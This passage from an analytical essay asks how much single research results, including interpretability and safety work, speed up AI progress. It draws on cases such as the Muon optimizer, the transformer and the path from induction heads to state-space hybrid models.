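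The table shows how strong a claim it is to say that another group would have done the same work within weeks. A 20% chance that another group reaches the same idea within a year is far above the rate for ordinary research, yet it gives a median wait of about three years. Even a 75% chance gives a median of six months. A median of three weeks would require a chance above 99.999% within a year, which would take 54 laboratories, each with an independent 20% chance per year.

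The wait may be only weeks if a rival has nearly finished, as with the three laboratories in an earlier example that were about to publish. The chance of discovery is then concentrated around the date when the rival expects to finish, rather than constant over time. But predicting such a short wait requires knowledge about particular rivals. It can't be inferred from the size of the field or from a general belief that others are close to the same idea.

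The average wait is longer than the median because a few waits are very long. At 20% per year, the average is 4.5 years. The average is the right figure to use when multiplying lead time by a speed-up to estimate acceleration.

Differences between ideas make the wait longer still. Suppose that half of all ideas have a 38% chance of a rival each year and the other half have only a 2% chance. The average is again 20%, but the median wait is nearly five years instead of three, because rivals find the popular half quickly and rarely find the rest. If nobody else has found a particular idea after two years, the probability that it belongs to the unpopular half rises from 50% to 71%.

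The chance may also change over time, because new tools can make an idea easier to reach, or researchers can move on and forget the question. Gwern Branwen's *Timing Technology* gives many examples of people who correctly foresaw a technology but got the date wrong, often by years. People had imagined virtual reality by the 1950s, long before computers and screens were good enough. Palmer Luckey, whose company made the Oculus Rift headset, said that somebody could have built it for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in mid-2008, but that "nobody was paying attention". The Rift didn't become widely known until 2012. Luckey's account makes him look farsighted, but if he is roughly right, an idea that thousands of people shared went unused for about four years after it became affordable.

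### How quickly do AI laboratories follow one another?

AI companies seem to catch up much faster than any of this suggests. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released R1 and Kimi k1.5, which worked in a similar way.

Both companies had seen o1 before they published such similar work in the same month, so they aren't a textbook pair of twins. OpenAI kept the details of its method secret, but it had announced that the model learned through reinforcement learning and did better when it spent longer reasoning. From this, other companies knew that the approach worked and roughly where to look, which also gave them a commercial reason to hurry. In Clancy's terms, OpenAI had turned an idea that might be important into one that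 everybody knew was important.

Without o1, another company would first have had to decide that the approach was worth a large investment. Suppose there was a 50% chance each year of some company making that decision, and the work then took four months. The median wait would have been 16 months, four times the lag between the release dates. The 50% is only an illustration. If DeepSeek or Moonshot had already committed to the approach before September 2024, the wait without OpenAI might have been close to four months. Release dates alone can't show which scenario is right, but a lag measured after a public demonstration probably understates how long someone would have taken to do the same thing unprompted.

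Similarly, Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. This is a lag in overall capability, which a company can close by, for example, buying more chips, reading published research or training on another model's answers, so it doesn't show how long others take to rediscover a single idea. It may also overstate the gap between competitors at the frontier, because another closed laboratory may be much closer to the leader than the best open model is.

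These lags are most useful for a project that follows a public demonstration. EleutherAI, for example, could reasonably expect others to copy GPT-3 within months. The lags are much less useful to the repair team, which has found something that nobody has demonstrated. If the team publishes its training method and three laboratories are using it four months later, this shows how fast they copy but gives no evidence about when they would have found the method themselves.

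### Does automated research shorten the wait?

Laboratories increasingly use AI systems to suggest ideas, write code and run experiments. If this lets them search through more ideas, rivals should reach the same idea sooner. When the rate at which they reach it is constant and low, a search ten times as fast would cut the median wait from about three years to 16 weeks. It is hard to find out whether automated research has sped up the search for any particular kind of idea, and there is very little evidence.

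The most relevant experiment, *ShadowMiner v1* (2026), tested a system that generates research hypotheses. The researchers cut off its source material at a fixed date, then checked whether the hypotheses appeared in research published afterwards. Of 103 hypotheses, 40 (39%) did. Because hypotheses on the same topic aren't independent, the researchers think the true rate could plausibly be between about 28% and 50%. Counting only matches with papers whose first public date is certain lowers the rate to 26%.

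So a machine can propose a fair number of ideas that people later publish, which suggests that a laboratory with such a system could reach some of them sooner. But a vague hypothesis is easy to match, and somebody still has to choose a hypothesis from the list and turn it into a working method. The rate also varied by topic, from 67% for models that combine text with images or other data to 17% for efficient inference (running models with less computation), the topic closest to the repair team's method. The low figure may be chance, though, because there were only about 11 hypotheses per topic on average.

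*Agora* (2026) reports on automated research agents that shared their results in a common record. Different accounts often posted identical scores, and in 76% of these matching pairs the two scores came within an hour of each other. The researchers warn against treating these matches as fast rediscovery, because identical scores can come from rerunning the same earlier work. The record does show fast copying. Of the 232 results that set a new best score, 194 led at least one other account to build on them within six hours. The agents also put most of their follow-up work into a single line of development and quickly abandoned the side branches.

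If many laboratories use similar AI systems, the systems may suggest similar ideas to all of them. Rivals would then reach those ideas at nearly the same time, but an idea the systems rarely suggest might take as long to be found as before, even if research speeds up overall.

Mathematicians have begun to report that AI beats them to results. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), one respondent had seen collaborators "have their papers killed by concurrent AI work". The same person was no longer sure what to work on, except problems they had thought of themselves that weren't in the published literature, and feared that someone would try to solve even those with AI. These are a few anecdotes from worried people, and mathematics suits automation unusually well because a proof is easier to check than most research. But the anecdotes roughly fit Clancy's distinction, since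 a famous open problem is a more obvious target for anyone with a capable AI system than a question only one person has asked, at least until somebody else hears of it.

Some respondents had also become reluctant to share unfinished work because they feared that someone would give the idea to an AI system and finish first. If researchers hide their work, fewer of them will learn that a rival is ahead and drop their own project. Duplicate discoveries could then become more common in the records even if AI didn't help anyone find ideas faster.

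## When is a single idea not replaceable?

If the counts of independent discoveries are roughly right, most ideas are found well before anyone else would have found them, but few of these ideas speed up a whole field. An idea is an exception to the "drop in the bucket" argument only if it has a large effect, nobody else is about to supply it or a good substitute, and people start using it well before they would have got it from somebody else.

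Each condition can fail on its own. In 1899, Frank Morley found that the lines dividing a triangle's angles into thirds meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Geometers had overlooked this for about 2,000 years, so the lead time might have been very long, but hardly anything depends on the theorem. The discovery of DNA's structure had an enormous effect and biologists took it up quickly, but James Watson and Francis Crick had competitors who were perhaps a year behind.

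Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but almost nobody took notice. In 1900, several botanists, including Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns, reported the same laws, and biologists began to build on them. Because Mendel's work had so little uptake before then, genetics started at about the time it would have started without him.

Suppose a rival would have published the idea L years after the project did. People take u years to start using the project's version, and would have taken v years to start using the rival's. The project then brings the idea into use L + v − u years sooner. For Mendel, this is roughly 34 + 0 − 34 = 0. Slow uptake doesn't always cancel a lead, though. If biologists would also have ignored de Vries and Correns for 34 years, Mendel would have kept his full 34-year lead.

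A team can also prevent uptake on purpose. In 1944, Alan Turing designed a portable speech encryption system that reportedly had no equivalent for more than a decade. The British government classified it and never deployed it, so it had no impact.

### Discoveries that nobody else was close to

People who want their own research to matter have debated online which discoveries were "highly counterfactual", meaning that nobody else was close to making them. Claude Shannon's theory of information is a popular candidate. The closest earlier work that participants could name came 20 years before it and lacked the central theorems.

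Einstein's work shows how hard it is to settle whether an idea was replaceable. He wrote that special relativity was ripe for discovery in 1905, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics. General relativity seems less replaceable, and one participant had heard that it might have taken until the 1970s without him. Another objected that David Hilbert almost beat Einstein to the final equations. But Hilbert was trying to finish a theory that Einstein had begun in 1907, and Einstein had already published the idea of curved spacetime in 1913. Hilbert's near success therefore shows little about how long it would have taken someone else to begin the theory.

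The best evidence on lead time comes from discoveries that were lost or ignored, because we can see what happened for a while without them. Évariste Galois died in 1832, and his work on equations and groups appeared only in 1846. As far as participants could tell, nobody else came close to it in those 14 years. But a discovery has no effect while it is lost, so the cases with the best evidence of a long lead are usually the ones with slow uptake.

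When people adopted a discovery at once, the evidence that it was irreplaceable is mostly testimony. Peers may say that none of them were close to it, but they may be being generous, and they can't know what their students would have found a year later. One participant asked two chatbots for examples of irreplaceable discoveries and had to delete many that several people had made independently.

### Muon, a cheap idea that spread quickly

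AI methods are easier to examine because researchers can rerun the alternatives. The Muon optimiser is a good test case because it came from outside the large laboratories, and companies were using it to train very large models within about a year.

An optimiser is the rule for updating a model's weights during training. The weights in each layer form a matrix, and after every batch of examples the computer calculates a second matrix, the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would change the model's error. AdamW, the standard optimiser, scales the update to each weight separately. Muon works on the whole matrix. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M and, in effect, splits this into directions and their strengths:

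M = UΣVᵀ

U and V contain the directions, and Σ contains the strengths. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1 and updates the weights by UVᵀ. The model then learns along many directions instead of mainly along the few strongest.

Calculating the split exactly would be slow, so Muon applies a short formula five times. Each round replaces a strength x with 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, and then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1.

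Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Muon* that the optimiser improved the speed record for training a small GPT-2 model by a factor of 1.35. They also used it to match the largest GPT-2 for $175 of computation. That price covers one training run and leaves out the failed experiments, but it shows how cheaply an outsider could test the method. According to the blogger varunneal, Muon came out of an open contest to train a GPT-style model as fast as possible. Keller Jordan, Muon's lead author, distrusts papers on new optimisers and has said, "I only trust speedruns." Contestants have a strong incentive to make the existing record as hard to beat as they can, so a new method is compared with a well-tuned one.

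Moonshot AI then tried Muon on larger models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that the original version's advantage shrank as models and datasets grew, partly because some weights became too large. They fixed this by pulling the weights slightly towards zero at each step, and also adjusted the size of the updates to the shape of each matrix. In models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the improved Muon needed about 52% as much computation as AdamW.

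Moonshot also trained a model with 16 billion parameters using Muon and an otherwise identical one using AdamW. At the same point in training, the Muon model scored higher on a programming test, 37.2% against 29.3%, but lower on a set of hard reasoning tasks, 43.2% against 45.3%.

According to the open-source AI software project PyTorch, Moonshot used a variant of Muon for its flagship model, Kimi K2, and Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. Companies adopted Muon quickly, at least among those that disclose their methods. Zhipu's choice to use it again for GLM-5 is weak evidence that the gain is real in large models.

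### How large is the gain?

Later comparisons mostly found smaller gains than Moonshot did. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimisers separately, so that AdamW was tuned as carefully as the alternatives. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in models with roughly 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient in models with 1.2 billion. At that larger size, Muon no longer improved the average score on ten practical tests. Extrapolating from their results, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

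Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disputed the decline. They derived rules for changing training settings, such as the learning rate, as a model grows. Muon's advantage stayed near a factor of 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters with these rules, but quickly disappeared with the wrong ones. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) gives a third estimate of the saving, a factor of 1.55.

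Such disagreements are unsurprising because a model's loss, the usual measure of its error, falls very slowly as computation increases. Qiu and colleagues note that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the computation needed. A small tuning mistake can therefore create or erase an optimiser's whole advantage. Wen and colleagues found that changing one setting in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as those claimed for many new optimisers.

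Moonshot's own results contain a hint of decline too. The ratio between its fitted curves for Muon and AdamW falls by about 8% with each tenfold increase in computation. If the curves held for a thousandfold increase, the ratio would fall from 1.92 to about 1.5, although this estimate is sensitive to rounding in the published figures.

The third column shows the days gained, calculated with the formula, if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the last column shows the same for growth of 8.6-fold a year.

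| Source of the estimate | Efficiency gain | Days at 15-fold growth | Days at 8.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1.92 | 88 | 111 |
| *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* | 1.55 | 59 | 74 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 | 45 | 57 |
| Wen and colleagues, largest models | 1.1 | 13 | 16 |

All these figures assume that the gain applies to everything a laboratory computes. Muon mainly helps with pretraining, the first and longest stage of learning from text. If pretraining takes only half of the relevant computation and Muon does nothing for the rest, the high estimate falls from 88 days to 37 and the low estimate from 13 to 6.

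The gain may also disappear in the later stages. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that once models had seen enough pretraining data, those trained with AdamW were better after fine-tuning. The reversal came sooner in larger models. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) concludes that Muon is "not a universally superior optimization method".

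Muon also takes longer per step. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon made more progress per step than AdamW in image-generation models of up to 15 billion parameters, but AdamW reached intermediate levels of loss in less time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a benchmark on small models, the reference version of Muon took up more than half of the training time. Good engineering can remove most of this extra time. When NVIDIA trained Kimi K2 with its own software, Muon reduced the useful work per second by only about 2%.

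A gain of around 1.4 in small models seems well supported. Nobody has published a controlled comparison at the size of Kimi K2, so the effect on frontier models could be close to zero or close to Moonshot's figure.

### Was Muon close to being found anyway?

Muon is related to Shampoo, an earlier optimiser published in 2018. Both treat the gradient as a matrix, but Shampoo uses running averages to rescale the update. In 2024, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse showed that Shampoo without the averages takes the step UVᵀ, which is Muon's step. They also co-authored Muon, so their insight contributed to the project rather than competing with it. The blogger leloykun has shown that CASPR, another optimiser from 2024, also reduces to Muon without its averaging.

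These similarities are easier to see now that Muon exists. Shampoo had been public for six years, and anyone could have removed its averages. Qiu and colleagues provide stronger evidence for replaceability, having got about the same 1.4-fold gain from Shampoo and its newer descendant, Soap. Muon's developers had compared their optimiser with both, so substitutes that made equally good use of computation already existed.

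But few large laboratories seem to have used them. Shampoo has to invert matrices, which is slow for wide layers and can be unstable, so engineers add workarounds. Muon is simpler and stores one running average per weight, while AdamW stores two. In the terms used for Mendel, L was about zero, but v, the wait before anyone would have used the substitute in a large model, may have been long. Without Muon's developers, a version that other people were willing to use would probably have arrived later.

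The earlier example assumed that a 2% saving speeds up research by 0.4%, which follows if the pace of research rises with the fifth root of effective compute. On the same assumption, if somebody would have produced an equally usable optimiser a year after Muon, then Muon brings distant milestones forward by about seven weeks under the high estimate and one week under the low one. If Soap or Shampoo would have caught on within three months, these gains fall to about 13 days and two days.

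### Why the transformer is an outlier

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, had a far larger effect than Muon. Earlier models often used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one word at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. A transformer can compare each word directly with all the earlier ones. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that switching to transformers helped as much as a sevenfold increase in computation, or nearly two years of progress in methods.

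Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) think the gain from this change was much larger. They also credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of 60-fold, so the published figures differ widely. Their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examines which inventions produced the 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012–2023.

First, they took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements raised the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Going from an LSTM to a transformer with all the improvements they tested cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

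They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. As computation increased, modern and older transformers improved at nearly the same rate, but LSTMs improved more slowly. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. If the curves are extended to 2017 levels of computation, the transformer would be about 77 times as efficient.

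The gap grows because the two designs have different scaling exponents. Suppose that the reducible part of an LSTM's loss falls as C⁻ᵃ, where C is computation, and a transformer's falls as C⁻ᵇ, with b larger than a. The transformer's advantage at equal loss is then proportional to

C^(1 − a/b)

where C is the LSTM's computation. If a were 0.08 and b were 0.10, every tenfold increase in C would raise the advantage by a factor of about 1.6. If the exponents were equal, the advantage would be the same at every size. Muon's advantage, in the studies most favourable to it, is of this constant kind.

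At 2023 levels of computation, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch from LSTMs to transformers supplied 352-fold, or 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A better balance between model size and training data supplied another 3.7-fold. Developers following advice from 2020 would have made models too large for their data, and this mistake did more harm as computing budgets grew. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gain on the same scale. Everything else on the list contributed a combined 2.6-fold.

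These shares depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 level of computation is more than a million times the level at which the fitted curves begin. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would greatly change the figure of 352. The list also leaves out better training data, which may have mattered more than the study suggests, and nearly everything since 2023. The finding that gains are concentrated is more believable than the exact percentages, because most of the changes the researchers tested directly had small effects.

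### Would another design have filled the gap?

With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a 77-fold gain is worth 1.6 years. Even this is probably too low, because estimates of yearly efficiency growth include the transformer's own contribution, which wouldn't have happened without it. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, everything else raised efficiency by only about 1.23-fold a year. With computation growing 4.1-fold a year, effective compute would have grown fivefold a year without the transformer, and the transformer would be worth 2.7 years.

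This compares a world with transformers to one where everybody kept using plain LSTMs. In reality, researchers would have improved the LSTM or looked for something else. By 2017, translation systems already combined LSTMs with attention, the mechanism that lets a model look back at particular words, so other groups had the transformer's main ingredient. The experiments also used a generic LSTM, not later variants such as xLSTM. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap. They found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas transformers have had years of it. If an improved LSTM had captured half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, the remaining gap would be about ninefold, and the transformer's value would fall to 1.3 years.

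Later alternatives to the transformer, such as state-space models, are weaker evidence that it was replaceable than they seem. They took years to become competitive, and their developers could borrow techniques from transformers and knew what performance to aim for. Without the transformer, researchers would have had more reason to look for other architectures but less idea of what was possible.

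A delay of one to three years seems plausible, though it could have been shorter if another group was already close to removing the LSTM and keeping only attention. The transformer is still very different from a 2% saving, because its effect was large and grew with scale, laboratories adopted it quickly, and the available substitutes were worse.

### Why averages and budgets mislead

If a few ideas account for most of the gain, the average project is a poor guide to any particular one. Suppose that out of 1,000 small teams, 20 each find a 2% gain worth 2.7 days, one finds an idea worth 88 days, and the other 979 find nothing. The average is 3.4 hours per team, but the typical team contributes nothing and one team contributes 62% of the total. If that team's idea is worth 2.7 years instead, the average rises to 25 hours and that team's share rises to 95%.

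Past experience may not reveal this. A funder who looks at 50 of these teams has a 95% chance of missing the important one and concluding that small projects barely matter. Nearly every team, including the one that is about to be the exception, can truthfully say that projects like theirs have never sped anything up.

A budget is an even worse guide to the largest possible effect. Suppose Muon's developers spent $1 million, which is probably too high. By the spending method, their work would be worth about ten minutes, given $50 billion of research spending a year. Even the low estimate of 13 days is more than a thousand times as much. The transformer came from Google, which is not a small group, but a small group could have afforded the experiment, since the team trained its largest model in three and a half days on eight chips.

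Computing power does affect who benefits from new methods. Gundlach and colleagues argue that large developers have gained far more than small ones because the biggest gains appear only at scale. A small team may therefore find a method that is of little use to the team itself but very useful to a frontier laboratory. The team may also overlook the method's value, since it can look unimpressive in a small model.

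### What a team can check before it publishes

The repair team can test whether its training method is general by trying it on ordinary text or images instead of software flaws. If the saving disappears, the method is probably tied to the team's own problem. Muon works on almost any matrix of weights, and its developers used it to set speed records in both image classification and language.

People will adopt an idea sooner if it is easy to copy. The core of Muon takes about a dozen lines of code, and Moonshot's version could reuse the settings engineers had already chosen for AdamW. A method that depends on private data or a complete redesign of the training software will spread more slowly. The team could give its draft to a colleague outside the project and time how long they take to reproduce the result.

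It is harder to check whether the gain persists with scale. The team should train models of at least three sizes, tune the standard method as carefully as its own at each size, and compare them only at the end of training, because Wen and colleagues found that the ranking can change late in a run. A saving that rises with model size from 2% to 3% to 4.5% is a much stronger warning than one that stays at 2%. But if a 2% change in loss corresponds to 40% of computation, a 2% saving in computation changes the loss by only about 0.1%. Wen and colleagues ignored differences of roughly that size when they tuned their optimisers. A small team may therefore be unable to tell a constant gain from a growing one, and asking a frontier laboratory to run a larger test would reveal the method.

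Finally, the team can look for rivals by listing the closest published methods, tuning the best of them, and measuring how much its own method still adds when combined with them. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, combined improvements kept only about two-thirds of their separate gains on a logarithmic scale, so a 2% saving might shrink to 1.3%. If an existing method already gives the same saving, the team should check whether laboratories use it. Shampoo went largely unused for six years after publication, which is a reason not to count a published substitute as a replacement until somebody has made it practical.

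## What became of the capability by-products of real safety and defence projects?

A team that runs these checks still has to guess what other people will do with its work. Three earlier worries about safety and defence projects can now be compared with what happened. Interpretability research probably contributed a little to a family of designs that several companies now use in large models. A published safety test may have inspired a popular program for running AI agents, but others were already building such programs. A US government contest produced systems for finding and repairing software flaws, and within about six months general models seem to have caught up with them at finding flaws.

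### Induction heads and a cheap test

Interpretability is the study of how models work inside. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), an interpretability paper from Anthropic, examines one kind of attention head. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that look back at earlier words and copy information from them. Induction heads do this to continue patterns. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and the word "Harry" comes up again, an induction head finds the word that followed the first "Harry" and makes "Potter" more likely to come next. The paper argues that these heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

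This was useful to people who wanted to replace attention with something cheaper. Because attention compares every word with all the earlier ones, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state-space model instead carries a running summary of fixed size. At each step it combines the old summary xᵢ₋₁ with the new input uᵢ, then reads an output yᵢ from the result:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

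yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

The model learns A, B, C and D during training. By 2022, such models did well on sound and other continuous signals but were clearly worse than transformers on text.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two small tests to find out why. In the induction-head test, a model reads 30 symbols and must recall the one that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3, d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2". Two-layer models are enough for these tests, so a designer can try many ideas before paying for a real training run.

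The researchers then designed a new layer, H3, to pass both tests. They also trained models with about 125 million parameters on web text and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose between, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction-head test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
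| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 contains two state-space models. The first stores the last few symbols, so the layer can detect that the previous symbol was "a". Multiplying the first model's output by the current input passes the "2" that follows "a" to the second model, which stores it for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, another multiplication outputs the "2".

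On its own, H3, which used an idea from interpretability, closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between Gated State Spaces and the transformer. Its advantage over Gated State Spaces, the older design, shrank to 0.2 points when the researchers kept two attention layers in each model, and both hybrids beat the transformer. So a design that had done badly on the tests achieved four-fifths of the H3 hybrid's lead over the transformer. The two attention layers can presumably do the recall themselves, which leaves less for a better state-space layer to add.

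### How much did H3 owe to interpretability?

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post, presented H3 as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. It quotes a passage in which the H3 researchers sketch how attention solves associative recall, "inspired by the construction" in Anthropic's paper. It also quotes a sentence in which the developers of Hyena, a follow-up to H3, thank researchers for their "mechanistic understanding of Transformers". That sentence isn't in the acknowledgments of the April 2023 version of the Hyena paper, but the main text includes a similar credit. Both teams therefore drew on interpretability research and acknowledged it.

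The debt to Anthropic is also smaller than the quotations suggest. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a 2016 paper on neural networks with short-term memory. Anthropic's contribution was a reason to care about the test, namely evidence that this skill accounts for most of a transformer's in-context learning. Fu and colleagues say the layer was inspired by state-space models and linear attention, which approximates attention with less computation by keeping a running sum.

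Some of the same people had been working on state-space models for years. Albert Gu, Tri Dao and colleagues published *HiPPO* (2020), which gave the H3 layer part of its name. It describes a way to compress a sequence's history into a fixed set of numbers by fitting polynomials to it. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) introduced S4, which made such models practical on long sequences. Both papers came before the induction heads paper. A group that already had S4 and wanted it to work on text would have looked for the reason it failed, and the 2016 test was already available. Without Anthropic's paper, they might have needed a few more months to choose that test.

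*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) introduced Hyena about two months after H3 and used much harder recall tests. On sequences of 131,000 symbols, Hyena got 97.2% right, while H3 got 0.6%. At 355 million parameters, Hyena roughly matched a GPT-style transformer on ordinary text with about 20% less computation.

Under the efficiency method, a 20% saving is worth about 30 days if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. But the 20% saving was for sequences of 2,000 symbols. Hyena used the hardware less efficiently than the best attention software, so it ran faster only on sequences longer than roughly 4,000 to 8,000 symbols. A laboratory that adopted Hyena for 2,000-symbol texts would have saved no time.

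### The forecast of 2023

The case study's author thought H3 and Hyena would "probably not shorten AI timelines much", because this type of architecture seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. They still took the example as a warning that understanding systems better also helps people improve them.

One commenter was more dismissive, writing that other researchers had credited interpretability for improvements before, but that as far as they knew, none of those improvements had contributed to the best models or survived scaling. They attributed this to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods with more computation tend to beat hand-built structure. When somebody asked for exceptions, a reply listed skip connections (which carry a layer's input past it), better ways of encoding word positions, and layer normalisation. All of these are standard parts of large models,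 so the rule has exceptions.

The same commenter conceded that a rare success could still have a very large effect, but thought H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction.

Others argued about whether capabilities or alignment benefits more from the same insight. One participant thought interpretability was harmful on balance because improving capabilities is easier than alignment and more people work on it, so capabilities researchers will get more out of any discovery. Another disagreed, answering that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add nothing, whereas a workable route to alignment would be valuable because there are so few. This reply applies the replacement claim to uses of an idea instead of the idea itself. It works well when the capability gain is a small saving that other methods also provide, but poorly if the discovery opens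 up a design that nobody else was going to try.

### From Mamba to hybrid models

Mamba superseded H3 and Hyena within a year. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) identified a weakness in both earlier designs. Their state-space models and convolutions apply the same fixed rule to every word, so they can't retain a name while ignoring a filler word. Mamba lets the rule depend on the current input, which Gu and Dao call selection.

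The same tests partly motivated Gu and Dao's work on Mamba. Mamba learned the induction-head task on sequences of 256 symbols and then solved it perfectly on sequences 4,000 times as long, while no other method they tried worked beyond twice the training length. Gu and Dao also describe H3 as the basis of most well-known state-space designs. Interpretability therefore influenced Mamba through both the choice of tests and the earlier H3 layer.

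But Gu and Dao's experiments allow a rough division of the credit for the improvement over H3. They trained models of about 350 million parameters and swapped one part at a time:

| Surrounding block | State-space layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | older S4 layer | 10.30 |
| H3 | selective layer | 8.95 |
| Mamba | older S4 layer | 10.54 |
| Mamba | selective layer | 8.69 |

Selection accounts for 1.35 of the 1.61 points between H3 and Mamba. The new block alone made the model slightly worse. Hyena scored 10.24 in the same comparison, barely better than H3, so its large lead on long recall tests brought little improvement on ordinary text.

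Selection has a long history of its own. In the simplest case, Gu and Dao show that it reduces to

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

where h is the summary, x is the input and g is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the input. This is the gate of older recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs. If g is near 0, the model ignores the current word and keeps its memory. If g is near 1, it replaces the memory. *HiPPO* had already tried a limited version of selection in 2020.

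Gu and Dao call selection "quite natural" and explain that earlier models avoided it because it would have made them slow. They solved this by keeping the summary in the fastest part of a graphics chip's memory and recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. This engineering did not draw on the study of induction heads. The older mathematics also had limited importance, because random starting values for one of the main matrices worked as well as the values derived from HiPPO's theory.

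Mamba with 3 billion parameters roughly matched transformers twice its size and generated text about five times as fast as a transformer of similar size. Gu and Dao warned that they had tested only small models. Their caution was sensible, because most of the designs that were scaled up to large models kept some attention.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines 12 public hybrids from four families, with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. Nemotron-H and Zamba2 combine attention with layers of Mamba-2, Mamba's successor. Qwen3.5 uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention. Kimi Linear, from Moonshot AI, replaces most of its attention with a related layer. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes such hybrids as deployed in frontier models.

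Gated DeltaNet descends partly from Mamba. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) cites the original paper, whose title describes improving Mamba-2 "with delta rule". The delta rule dates from 1960. Gated DeltaNet applies it by treating the model's memory as a table of keys and values. Before storing a new value, the layer checks what the memory already returns for that key and writes only the difference. According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), Kimi's version adds finer control over forgetting, so some parts of the memory can fade while others stay.

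Associative recall tests whether a model can look up a value by its key. The test through which interpretability influenced design in 2022 therefore still measures an ability designers want from these layers, although the layers look very different from H3.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares designs at several sizes, which gives some evidence of whether the gains survive scaling. Lower scores are better. In mathematics, the transformer went from 0.724 at 600 million parameters to 0.622 at 1 billion. A hybrid with three Mamba-2 layers per attention layer went from 0.714 to 0.638, so it was better than the transformer at the smaller size but worse at the larger one. A hybrid with the same proportion of Gated DeltaNet layers went from 0.694 to 0.604 and was better than the transformer at both sizes. The results for code and question answering follow the same pattern. Gated DeltaNet's lead was smaller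 at 1 billion parameters than at 600 million in all three subjects, and these models are too small to show what happens at 397 billion. But Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and Moonshot presumably made their own comparisons before they committed large training runs to such designs.

The 2023 forecast and the commenter's rule held for H3 and Hyena, but the forecast was too confident about their type of architecture. Descendants of the two designs spread to large models within about three years. Someone who stopped checking in 2024 would have counted this case as a clear success for the "drop in the bucket" argument.

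### An estimate for interpretability's share

Many steps led from induction heads to Qwen3.5, and most came from other work: S4, linear attention, gating, the delta rule and a lot of chip programming. Rival researchers were also working on each step. Gated State Spaces appeared before H3, and by 2023 other serious attempts to build language models without full attention included RWKV and RetNet.

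Suppose that hybrids are 1.2 times as efficient as transformers, and that Anthropic's paper brought them forward by one to six months. If research speed again rises with the fifth root of effective compute, research is 3.7% faster during that time, and distant milestones arrive one to seven days sooner. Seven days seems too high for a paper that supplied one of several motivations for hybrids, since it exceeds Christiano's guess of a few days for his own work at OpenAI. An effect of about one day is easier to believe.

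Even a day would be more than the spending method attributes to the repair team's $5 million. Nobody could have seen such a contribution in the Anthropic paper itself, which proposes no new architecture and saves no computation. The checks for a training method, such as measuring its gain at three sizes, can't be applied to a finding like this. A team would have to ask which unsolved problem in model design the finding explains, and who is working on it.

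### ARC Evals and AutoGPT

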